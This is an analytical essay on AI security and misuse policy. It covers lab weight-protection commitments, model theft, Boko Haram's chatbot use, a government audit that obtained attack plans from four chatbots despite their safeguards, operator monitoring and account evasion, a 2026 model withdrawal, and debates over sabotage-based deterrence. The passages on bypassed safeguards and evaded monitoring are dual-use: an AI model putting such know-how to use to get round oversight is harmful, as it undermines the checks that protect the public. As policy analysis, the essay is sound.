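A government that could never train a frontier model might still be able to steal one, because theft costs far less than training. The $10 million budget for a standard state operation is about a hundredth of what it would cost to rent the chips for Grok 4's training run. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million of its military budget on hacking.

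### What the companies promise

Anthropic's own rules distinguish between state and non-state attackers. Its 2025 policy required it to check that models with certain dangerous abilities were "highly protected against non-state attackers" who might try to steal the weights, a standard it called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). In May 2025, the month it first released models with ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the standard. Until then, the only insiders the standard did not cover were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The change extended that exception to all sophisticated insiders and to any insider whom a state had recruited or coerced. A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan, was roughly the kind of employee the narrowed standard does not cover.

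GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that the industry reach roughly SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, or can automate AI research. It will not commit to this alone, because pausing to improve its security might only let less careful rivals take the lead.

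*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of the reasons for the rewrite, also cites RAND's judgement that robust protection against states is "currently not possible". RAND said this only about SL5. It expected SL4 to slow a company's work considerably but did not call SL4 impossible, so concern about rivals is the better reason for not promising SL4.

Once models can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to show that stealing the weights would not significantly help even a team backed by a leading state to cause a catastrophe. It suggests that SL4 would be about enough. This leaves a gap, because RAND defines SL4 as stopping most standard state operations but not top-priority ones, and a model that can automate AI research would be an obvious top priority. Anthropic adds that developers who are all bound by a credible safety regime need not treat one another as threats. An agreement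 between the United States and China could therefore reduce the security each needs, but it would not restrain other countries.

In its published goals, last updated in October 2026, Anthropic hopes to remain well protected against "most attackers" and says it cannot guarantee any specific level of protection in future. This wording is vaguer than the 2025 version. Anthropic aims to finish broadly tightening its security by July 2027, although it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as early as the start of that year. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be practical within one or two years, but by October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

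OpenAI has said less about which attackers it expects to stop. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes OpenAI's October 2023 statement that it did not share the weights of its unreleased models with anyone except Microsoft. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI required security controls for models with "high" capability in areas such as biology. At the "critical" level, it would halt development until it had specified adequate controls. The framework describes types of controls but does not specify which kinds of attackers they are meant to stop.

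Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's security levels. The February 2025 version recommended SL2 for models that could substantially help a poorly resourced attacker cause mass casualties, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that can automate it. These were minimums for the whole industry, and Google's own security may be better. But SL2 is weak for a model that terrorists would want, because under RAND's classification, stopping well-resourced terrorist groups takes SL3.

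### How good the security is now

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's latest risk assessment, reports that ASL-3 is meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not governments that attack through previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop such attacks.

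Outside assessments differ on whether the companies can stop criminals. *Closing the AI Security Gap* places frontier companies at roughly SL3. *After Mythos*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes most of them as vulnerable to highly capable criminals as well as states. The more pessimistic view seems closer to the truth for any company that cannot stop a skilled insider, since RAND counts insiders among the attackers SL3 should defeat. A company's security is hard to check from outside. Anthropic's risk report, for example, lists ten security controls, but the public version leaves out its caveats about six of them.

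By December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights, but insiders and partners had leaked some. Meta's LLaMA spread online in March 2023 after the company shared it with selected researchers, and Mistral, a French developer, confirmed a leak in January 2024.

In the best-documented intrusion of 2026, the intruders used a model but did not get its weights. In April, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because of its hacking capabilities. The contractors had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic cut them off within 90 minutes of finding out, which it could not have done if they had copied the weights.

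Other contractors had dangerous access without breaking in. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people working through outside vendors used Anthropic's models without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse, but the error that disabled the filters had also stopped them from recording suspicious requests at the time. Someone who can get advice on a pathogen through a job rating a chatbot's answers has little need to steal the weights.

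The lack of a confirmed theft since then would be weak evidence that the weights are safe. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation that would class the theft of a powerful model's weights as a "critical safety incident", but a company can only report a theft it has noticed.

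A thief also needs to succeed only once. Suppose five companies have models with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 5 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23 per cent. With thirty companies, it is 79 per cent.

Anthropic expects the weights to become harder to protect because it is spreading its models across more data centres, some less secure than others, and because better AI is making attackers more capable. If a model can do much of the work of the hundred specialists RAND describes, a criminal group may one day be able to mount an operation that now takes a state. Closing other routes, through stricter customer checks and defences against distillation, also makes stealing the weights comparatively more attractive.

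### What a thief would do with the weights

A government that steals a model's weights has good reasons to keep them secret. Publishing them would give every other country the same advantage, and the victim would learn of the theft and look for how the spies got in. If China secretly stole a model, the United States could lose its lead without terrorists gaining anything. But the weights would then exist in two countries, and their safety from criminals would depend on the less secure one.

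A criminal group could use the model in its own attacks, demand a ransom for not publishing it, or sell it. Each buyer could resell the file, so the price should fall quickly. Ransom demands are credible because gangs sometimes carry out their threats. In March 2022 the extortion gang Lapsus$ stole source code from Microsoft and posted some of it online. An employee who believes AI should be free for everyone might publish the weights without asking for money.

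The effect of leaking stolen weights depends on how soon a comparable open-weight model would have appeared anyway. If one would have appeared eight months after the original model's release, and a thief publishes the stolen weights three months after release, other criminals get the capability five months early. If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, comparable open-weight models would take longer to appear and each theft would matter more.

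### The leak of the NSA's hacking tools

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on electronic communications, lost control of some of its hacking tools. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers put some of them up for auction. The auction attracted few bids, and in April 2017 the group published a large collection for free. The collection included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows.

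Other states used EternalBlue within weeks. In May 2017 it helped spread WannaCry, ransomware that the American and British governments attributed to North Korea. According to RAND, WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. NotPetya, which the same governments attributed to the Russian military, followed in June and cost its victims more than $10 billion. Criminals also used EternalBlue, for example to install cryptocurrency-mining software on other people's computers.

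At least one group had some of the tools before the Shadow Brokers published them, and kept quiet about it. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that Buckeye, a group researchers have linked to the Chinese government, had been using versions of them since March 2016, and thought Buckeye might have copied them from an NSA attack. Ordinary criminals got the tools only after publication.

Microsoft had released a fix a month before EternalBlue leaked, and computers that had installed it were safe from that tool. No fix can disable a leaked model, and people can keep using it to look for new flaws after the old ones have been repaired. However, a model as large as K3 needs 24 data-centre chips, while EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer.

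Nobody has publicly established who the Shadow Brokers were, but many researchers and former American officials suspected Russian intelligence. If they were right, a state gave powerful hacking tools to criminals, perhaps to embarrass the United States. A government might do the same with a stolen model if it already had an equally good one, or lacked the chips to make much use of the stolen one. SL3 would not prevent this, because it would not keep that government from stealing the weights.

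## Hosted models: Boko Haram's chatbot accounts and the June 2026 withdrawal of two Claude models

A company that keeps a model's weights private and serves users from its own computers has far more control over the model than a company that publishes the weights. Two events in the summer of 2026 tested that control. In July a Cambridge researcher reported that Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-eastern Nigeria, had used six commercial chatbot services to build bombs and plan attacks. A month earlier, the American government had ordered Anthropic to block foreigners from using two of its models, and Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone.

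### What former fighters described

The Boko Haram conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced about 3.1 million, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. The movement has two rival factions, JAS and the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State network. Antonia Juelich, of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, held 57 interviews with 27 former members of the two factions. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

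The former members named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) describes a session in 2023 or 2024 at which dozens of members sat around a big screen while foreign trainers, probably from the Islamic State network, showed them how to use the chatbots. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, helped set up accounts and gave advice afterwards. JAS received its training from other jihadist contacts.

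Both factions then set up AI units, which included engineers and bomb-makers. Former commanders told Juelich that the units had five to 20 members, though *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Dominican Republic Post, describes a JAS unit of 23 people in a solar-powered room. Lower-ranking fighters generally could not use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit, which sent back the answers. A handful of accounts could therefore serve a large armed group, and the companies running the chatbots had little unusual traffic to notice.

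Members used chatbots for almost anything that came up, including identifying captured weapons, looking for faults in their own and reviewing failed attacks. After a trench stopped one assault on a military base, ISWAP fighters used AI to learn how to jump it on motorcycles, practised, and got across the next time. Bomb-makers often kept a laptop beside them as they worked. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one former fighter said, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026).

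One interviewee claimed that bomb-makers had learned from AI which chemicals would produce a heavier explosion. Another recalled an attack in which 60 of 200 fighters died, and said the group had learned from AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20.

### How far to believe them

This testimony comes from people recalling events a year or more later. Most of what they described happened in 2023 and 2024, and only one could speak about 2025, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Some may have exaggerated, or credited the chatbots with lessons that came from the foreign trainers or from experience. For example, a commander who had just lost 60 men could have decided to send fewer next time without a chatbot's advice. Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, or claim that any attack would have failed without it. The broad outline is more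 credible than the details, because former members of two rival factions described similar units and training.

Google disputed the findings. *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a *New York Times* article, quotes a spokesman as saying that company experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". OpenAI told the *Washington Examiner* that it designs its systems to refuse requests for help with weapons or violence, and that it can disable an account, block related ones and work with the police. Anthropic described similar safeguards but said that no company could counter these threats alone.

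The companies could resolve part of this dispute from their own records, which might show what the chatbots told Boko Haram. They would first have to identify the accounts the group used.

The group's use of AI was still conventional, according to HSToday. Some former members were open to using mass-casualty weapons, but nothing in the interviews suggests that AI had brought them closer to having one. The laboratory trials with novices also give limited reason to expect that models of that period would have done so.

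Many terrorism researchers think this is the general pattern. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that terrorists will rely on commercial and open-source tools, with an effect that is "cumulative rather than revolutionary". In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the assumption that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. Even so, research by Broekaert and a colleague, Webber, found a significant rise during 2025 in plots involving commercial AI tools, according to Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026).

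The sceptics are probably right that AI has so far made familiar kinds of attack more efficient. That can still lead to many more deaths when a group already kills on a large scale. The conflict has caused roughly 2,500 deaths a year since the insurgency began in 2009. If AI raised that by, for illustration, 5 per cent, it would add about 125 deaths a year, several times as many as Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attacks caused in total.

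### Have the safeguards improved?

The companies say their safeguards are much stronger than in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded their safety commitments in July 2026 and concluded that most had weakened over the previous year. But commitments are an indirect measure of how strong the safeguards are, and official testers soon provided a better one.

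In spring 2026 investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the American government for Congress, posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that all four produced feasible attack plans, each in less than 12 hours. Two plans were for car bombs meant to cause mass casualties, and two were for attacks on the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

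None of the information was new. GAO says the services did in hours what might otherwise take weeks or months, but it did not test how long the same work would take with a search engine. The result also agrees with Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark, which three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

In every GAO test, the investigators triggered the service's safeguards, which refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators still finished their plans after only a short interruption.

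### What operators can do about a user

An operator can check customers' identities, monitor their requests, close their accounts or withdraw the model. Operators' threat reports show that they use these powers against both criminals and states. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts linked to five state-backed groups, two from China and one each from Russia, Iran and North Korea. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 described a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Another user, who had little skill, built ransomware with Claude's help and sold it for $400 to $1,200. When Anthropic discovered the Chinese spying campaign in September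 2025, it spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and warning the victims.

These reports, like the IAEA's database of lost nuclear material, contain only cases that somebody noticed and chose to publish. They also show that operators often act late. The extortionist had reached 17 organisations and the Chinese group about 30 before Anthropic stopped them.

Monitoring is hard partly because dangerous users are rare. Suppose a service has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are planning attacks, and its software flags 90 per cent of the plotters and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 900 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users will be plotters. The operator can have staff read all those conversations, or raise the threshold and miss more plotters. Many of Boko Haram's questions, such as how to maintain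 a machine or jump a ditch, would look harmless at any threshold.

Closing an account helps only while the user cannot replace it. HSToday reports that Boko Haram's trained users moved to another account if an operator blocked one. If an operator takes D days on average to detect and close an account, and the user needs R days to get another, the user has access for this share of the time:

D / (D + R)

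If the operator takes 14 days to detect an account and the user takes one day to replace it, the user has access 93 per cent of the time. The operator could reduce this to 50 per cent by detecting accounts within a day, or by using thorough identity checks to make replacing them take 14 days. But Boko Haram used six services. If each were available to it half the time, independently of the others, it would have access to at least one on 98 per cent of days (1 − 0.5^6). Juelich draws the same conclusion, telling the Washington Examiner that "we are only as strong as the weakest one".

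A passport check can confirm that the person named on an account exists without revealing who uses the account. Islamic State contacts outside Nigeria helped the units manage their accounts and paid subscriptions, so the named person may never have used the chatbot. Some impostors may not need an accomplice, since The Republic of Agora (2026) reports that people have used AI-generated faces and voices to try to pass identity checks at financial companies.

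Intelligence agencies may know who the accomplice is, but they cannot see the account, and the operator who can see it does not know about the accomplice. Rebecca Hersman, a national security specialist, has proposed a centre where officials and company representatives with security clearances could combine what they know. This could help against an organised group whose helpers are already under surveillance, but it would do less against a lone attacker unknown to any agency. It would also let governments see more of what people ask chatbots, which is a serious drawback because nearly all of those people have done nothing wrong.

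Closing accounts also doesn't stop the group from running its own model. In 2024 a unit with laptops and solar panels had good reason to prefer hosted services, but small open-weight models have since improved. By November 2026 Willison (2026), a programmer, was running the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen 3.8 on a laptop. Operators' control over Boko Haram's use of AI therefore depends on their hosted models remaining clearly more useful than the ones the group can download.

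### The order of 12 June

An operator's most drastic option is to withdraw a model altogether. Late on 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Kahn (2026) reports that the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar the company from providing them without a licence to any foreign national, whether in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own employees.

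The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans. The company did so to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not have sorted all its users by nationality in one evening. An operator usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, none of which establishes nationality. A business customer might have thousands of employees using one contract, and Anthropic would have had to ask each business which employees were American.

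The government's reasons are less clear. According to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order*, an official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards on Mythos. Anthropic said the concern was a possible way around Fable 5's limits on cybersecurity tasks such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic and the administration had been in dispute for months, and the Defense Department had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in March. This dispute makes it harder to judge how far the order reflected a technical danger.

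Access returned in two stages. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees. Fortune (2026) reports that these organisations were a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and that the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, ending what Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) calls an 18-day standoff. Anthropic began restoring access on 1 July.

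The withdrawal worked in that Anthropic could switch off two frontier models within hours, which Moonshot could not have done with Kimi K3 after publishing it. But foreign spies and terrorists lost access only because everyone did, and they could still use Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or its competitors' models.

### Is a chatbot's answer an export?

Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Export law covers goods, software and technology that leave the country. It also covers "deemed exports", the term used in Lutnick's letters, in which someone inside the United States gives controlled technology to a foreigner. These rules are hard to apply to a hosted model because its users receive only answers, while the weights stay in the data centre.

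Earlier official guidance supports the view that remote access to a hosted model is not an export. BIS advised in 2009 that a company renting out computing power over the internet was generally providing a service, and so was not exporting anything to its customer. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, mainly because of rented chips, which suggests that existing law did not clearly cover such access. China's draft rules of October also leave out foreigners who use a model through a website or app.

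The opposing argument is based on the law's purpose. Someone looking for flaws in a bank's software can find them about as well through a subscription to a model as with its weights, so a control that doesn't cover subscriptions misses most of the danger. A second argument is that an answer might contain something the law already restricts, such as technical data about a weapon. This argument is stronger legally, but it supports a narrower rule that covers certain answers rather than all access to a model.

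Treating access as an export is also difficult in practice because the licensing system was built for shipments, where an exporter knows the buyer and has weeks to fill in forms. A chatbot operator has millions of users and answers them in seconds. BIS avoided this problem in its November rule on rented computing by requiring the licence from whoever supplies the chips, which are physical goods with a known destination.

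EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. The department lifted its order without settling whether export law already gives it that power.

### Giving defenders a head start

A company worried about a model's hacking ability can also choose in advance who can use it. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which it gave to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. OpenAI set up a programme that checks the identities of individual security workers, and said in April that it would expand the programme to thousands of people. But it first released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, the same day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful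 Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The organisations with early access found many security flaws. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a single release of its Firefox browser, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that the model had found. Once installed, such fixes protect users from spy agencies as well as ransomware gangs.

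Epoch AI puts the hacking skills of open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier, which would give defenders until around October or November 2026 before a downloadable model matches Mythos Preview. The tests of Kimi K3 in July are consistent with that estimate, since K3 could not produce a complete attack on the Chrome browser and the strongest closed models often could. Six months is long enough to repair a browser that updates itself, but much less adequate for hospital equipment or power stations, where owners may install fixes once a year. Finding flaws was also faster than fixing them. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, developers had fixed less than 1 per cent of the flaws the model had found.

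The June order used up some of this head start because it cut off defenders too. Defenders on the government's list lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, about 7 per cent of the six and a half months, and everyone else lost it for longer.

Choosing users in advance reduces the identity problem because the operator has far fewer people to check. But it leaves out useful defenders, especially small ones that no one at Anthropic or in Washington has heard of. People who are not on the list can also still get in, as contractors did when they obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

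## The proposal to deter states and deny terrorists, and its critics

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, is the fullest plan for treating rival states and terrorists differently. Dan Hendrycks, who directs a non-profit research group called the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then running the data company Scale AI. The plan uses the threat of sabotage to deter the United States and China from using AI to dominate each other, but does not try to keep China from building powerful AI. Terrorists are less predictable, so the plan relies on denying them access to dangerous AI.

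*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three alternatives. Publishing everything would arm terrorists. A voluntary pause would fail because armies want the abilities that would trigger it, and nobody could check who was cheating. A secret American crash programme would not stay secret, because satellites would find it, and China would not wait for it to succeed.

### Deterring states with the threat of sabotage

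Superintelligence means AI that is vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. A country that built and controlled it might be able to dictate terms to every other country. If the country lost control, the AI might endanger everyone. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, and a government that expects this has less reason to start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could destroy the other even after being attacked. They believe MAIM already exists.

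*Superintelligence Strategy* describes AI systems doing AI research without human help as the most worrying kind of project. It gives the example of 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year.

A rival could respond in stages, beginning by spying on the developer's messages and phones. It could then secretly sabotage the training, for example by blackmailing an employee into corrupting the data or by making chips fail more often. If that failed, it could openly hack the data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

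Hendrycks and colleagues want both sides to make these stages clear in advance, so that neither mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres far from cities and agreeing not to fortify them. Their precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to attack.

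The standoff is meant to be temporary. Governments that fear sabotage might accept inspections to show that a data centre is only serving customers. AI systems could inspect the site and report whether it was breaking the rules, without revealing its trade secrets. If relations improved, several countries could eventually supervise slow, automated AI research together and share the benefits.

### Would the threat work?

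A rival can sabotage a project only if it recognises the project in time. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are doing, and the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions or to run automated research. If research went ten times as fast, spies who noticed three months late would have missed two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that spying is easy. They write that one unknown flaw in the messaging service Slack or in the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. That is plausible at present, since Anthropic says no frontier developer can stop governments that attack through unknown flaws. But companies are trying to improve their security, and if they succeed, their rivals will see less.

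Intelligence agencies can also be wrong. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects and one of them is a bid for dominance. If the agencies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the bid and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accusing each of the other projects, they will raise an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. About two in three alarms would point to a harmless project. Inspections would help more with this problem than better spying, but they require an agreement that does not yet exist.

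It is also doubtful that governments would carry out the threat. As evidence that leaders consider preventive attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Clinton administration likewise considered bombing North Korea's reactor site but negotiated instead. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq and Syria, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons, as China and the United States now can.

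The authors answer that bombing is probably unnecessary. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so sabotage can pass for an accident, which lowers the risk of retaliation. This makes sabotage more likely but weakens it as a deterrent, because a developer who blames a failed run on bad luck will try again. A developer who discovers the damage can usually restore an earlier saved copy of the model, much as Iran replaced the centrifuges that Stuxnet wrecked.

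The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power with well-hidden missiles can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, a country that waits too long may lose the ability to respond. Each side therefore has reason to strike early on poor evidence, and to hide or speed up its own project.

Hendrycks and colleagues think hiding is impractical. Burying a giant data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. The site would be very hard to expand, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. This is a good argument against a single underground site but a weaker one against research spread across many ordinary data centres. Spreading research is easier than spreading a training run because finished models can work without constantly exchanging results.

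MAIM is therefore more convincing as a reason for the two governments to negotiate inspections than as a description of how they already deter each other.

### Denying terrorists chips, weights and models

Denying terrorists dangerous AI supports the plan to deter states, since extremists with a large stock of chips would not respond to threats as a government might. Hendrycks and colleagues want to secure three things, and cite precedents for each.

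| What to secure | Precedents | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls on nuclear material; the Australia Group, in which countries coordinate export controls against chemical and biological weapons | Licences that record where each chip is, site visits, tamper-evident cameras, chips that report their location |
| Weights | Secrecy about weapons designs; vetting of people who know them; the treaty banning biological weapons | Staff vetting, limits on who can reach the weights, an international ban on publishing models with expert virology skills |
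| Models in use | Screening of DNA orders; chemical plants that neutralise a hazardous substance if someone extracts it without permission | Training models to refuse, filters, identity checks, government tests, legal liability for developers |

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from known landmarks. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be less than 150 kilometres away. Its software could shut it down if it left the approved country, require regular permission for the chip to keep working, or block connections to chips not on an approved list.

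Proponents argue that denying terrorists chips would substantially limit them, because the correlation between the computation used to train a model and its test scores is more than 95 per cent. But reaching a given level of capability takes less computation every year, so such a limit gradually stops working.

The authors want model weights secured against well-funded terrorists and employees who believe AI should be free, but not against the most capable states. They think trying to stop those states would take years and do more harm than good. At most American AI companies, more than a tenth of the researchers are Chinese nationals, and forcing them out would send their skills abroad. China would also see moving the remaining researchers to an isolated site as a bid for dominance. The authors suggest that publishing weights that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction may be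 a far greater threat than losing them to a rival superpower.

For models in use, the proposal cites systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts to bypass their safeguards before one succeeded. Ordinary safeguards have since done worse, as the federal auditors' test of four chatbots in spring 2026 showed.

No single measure has to be perfect, because each can stop attempts that another misses. If three independent measures each stopped 80 per cent of attempts, only 0.2^3, or 0.8 per cent, would get past all of them. But if a company publishes a model's weights, two of the three measures no longer work, because nobody needs to steal the weights and users can remove the safeguards. In this example, 20 per cent of attempts would then succeed. The proposed ban on publishing models with expert virology skills is therefore essential to the plan, and it would need China's agreement.

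The proposal suggests that China might agree out of self-interest. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure poorly guarded uranium and chemical weapons to keep them from terrorists, through the Nunn–Lugar programme. By the same reasoning, the United States should want China to keep track of its AI chips. But the United States is also trying to keep the best chips out of China, so Chinese companies would probably not want to give inspectors a list that included smuggled ones.

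### Toner: use the delay to prepare

Toner agrees that AI could make catastrophic attacks easier and that some people would attempt them, but she objects to denial as a lasting policy. She argues that any given AI capability keeps getting cheaper, so officials would have to monitor more people and smaller computers every year, and would still eventually fail.

She would treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", a period in which governments know what terrorists will soon be able to do with AI and can still prepare for it. Its length is

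buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear warning

A government can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide availability, for example by asking developers to wait before publishing weights, or by getting an earlier warning through better forecasts and uplift trials. Suppose a clear warning comes six months before the first model with a dangerous skill, and an open-weight model matches it ten months after that. The buffer is then 16 months. If the necessary defences take three years to build from the warning, people are exposed for 20 months. Delaying the open-weight model by a year would reduce this to eight months.

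Toner suggests defending against hackers by training the operators of power and water systems, using the best models to build new defensive tools before attackers have anything comparable, and planning how to recover from a major attack. She suggests defending against engineered diseases by screening DNA orders, developing vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, stockpiling masks and other protective gear, and detecting outbreaks sooner. She offers these as a sketch, since she is not an expert in either field. Several of the disease measures would also save lives in a natural pandemic, so they would have some value even if no terrorist ever used AI.

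Toner still accepts some measures to deny access. She favours the current practice of keeping the newest models private for months or longer before comparable open ones appear. She also thinks chips that report their location might help verify an agreement between the United States and China, but doubts they would stop terrorists.

She also doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. If several new dangers arrived within a few years, along with economic upheaval and the risk of losing control of AI, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". Someone might also find a technique that suddenly made already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no time to prepare.

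Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree less than it first appears, because both sides would delay the spread of dangerous AI and use the time to prepare. Toner reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but the April 2025 version of their paper calls nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" and says it gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile equipment.

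They differ more on how much preparation can achieve. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a lasting advantage in biology and against infrastructure, because cures take a long time to develop and some operators leave flaws unrepaired for years or decades. If they are right, a buffer of a year or two will not be enough, and governments will have to choose between stricter controls and accepting the danger.

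### Kapoor and Narayanan: what strict controls would cost

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case against strict denial in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how far it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process.

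Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear controls took decades of diplomacy, continuing inspections and even military confrontation. Governments could at least partly enforce them because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. The main techniques are well known, and other countries can match the best models within months. To deny AI to terrorists, a government would have to restrict published weights and even access to hosted models. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that it would then require approval for every release, control where researchers may travel, and want similar powers over the next dangerous technology.

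They also give examples of government overreach. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. Programs that search automatically for software flaws have long worked on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Attackers and defenders both use them, but defenders have gained more because they have better access to the software they test.

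These examples are less reassuring about biology, where nobody can send out a fix overnight. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that a biological attack still requires materials, equipment and practical skill, and that governments can act on those directly by screening DNA orders and tracking dangerous materials. This is a good answer as long as the physical steps remain difficult. But DNA screening also burdens companies that have done nothing wrong, which is one of their objections to strict controls on AI. Controls should be judged by how heavy the burden is and how much safety they add, and a six-month delay before publishing one unusually dangerous model might pass that test.

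Their argument against relying on denial alone is stronger. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat such a policy, and the damage would be worse if governments had prepared nothing else. Hendrycks and colleagues want several layers of control as well as better defences, so the criticism applies less to them than to a government that adopted their controls but neglected the defences.

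That danger is realistic, and Kapoor and Narayanan partly explain why. Better defences require new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, which they say the American government is bad at providing. But restricting an AI company may take only one order from the executive branch. The June 2026 order against Anthropic took effect within hours and cut off defenders along with everyone else.

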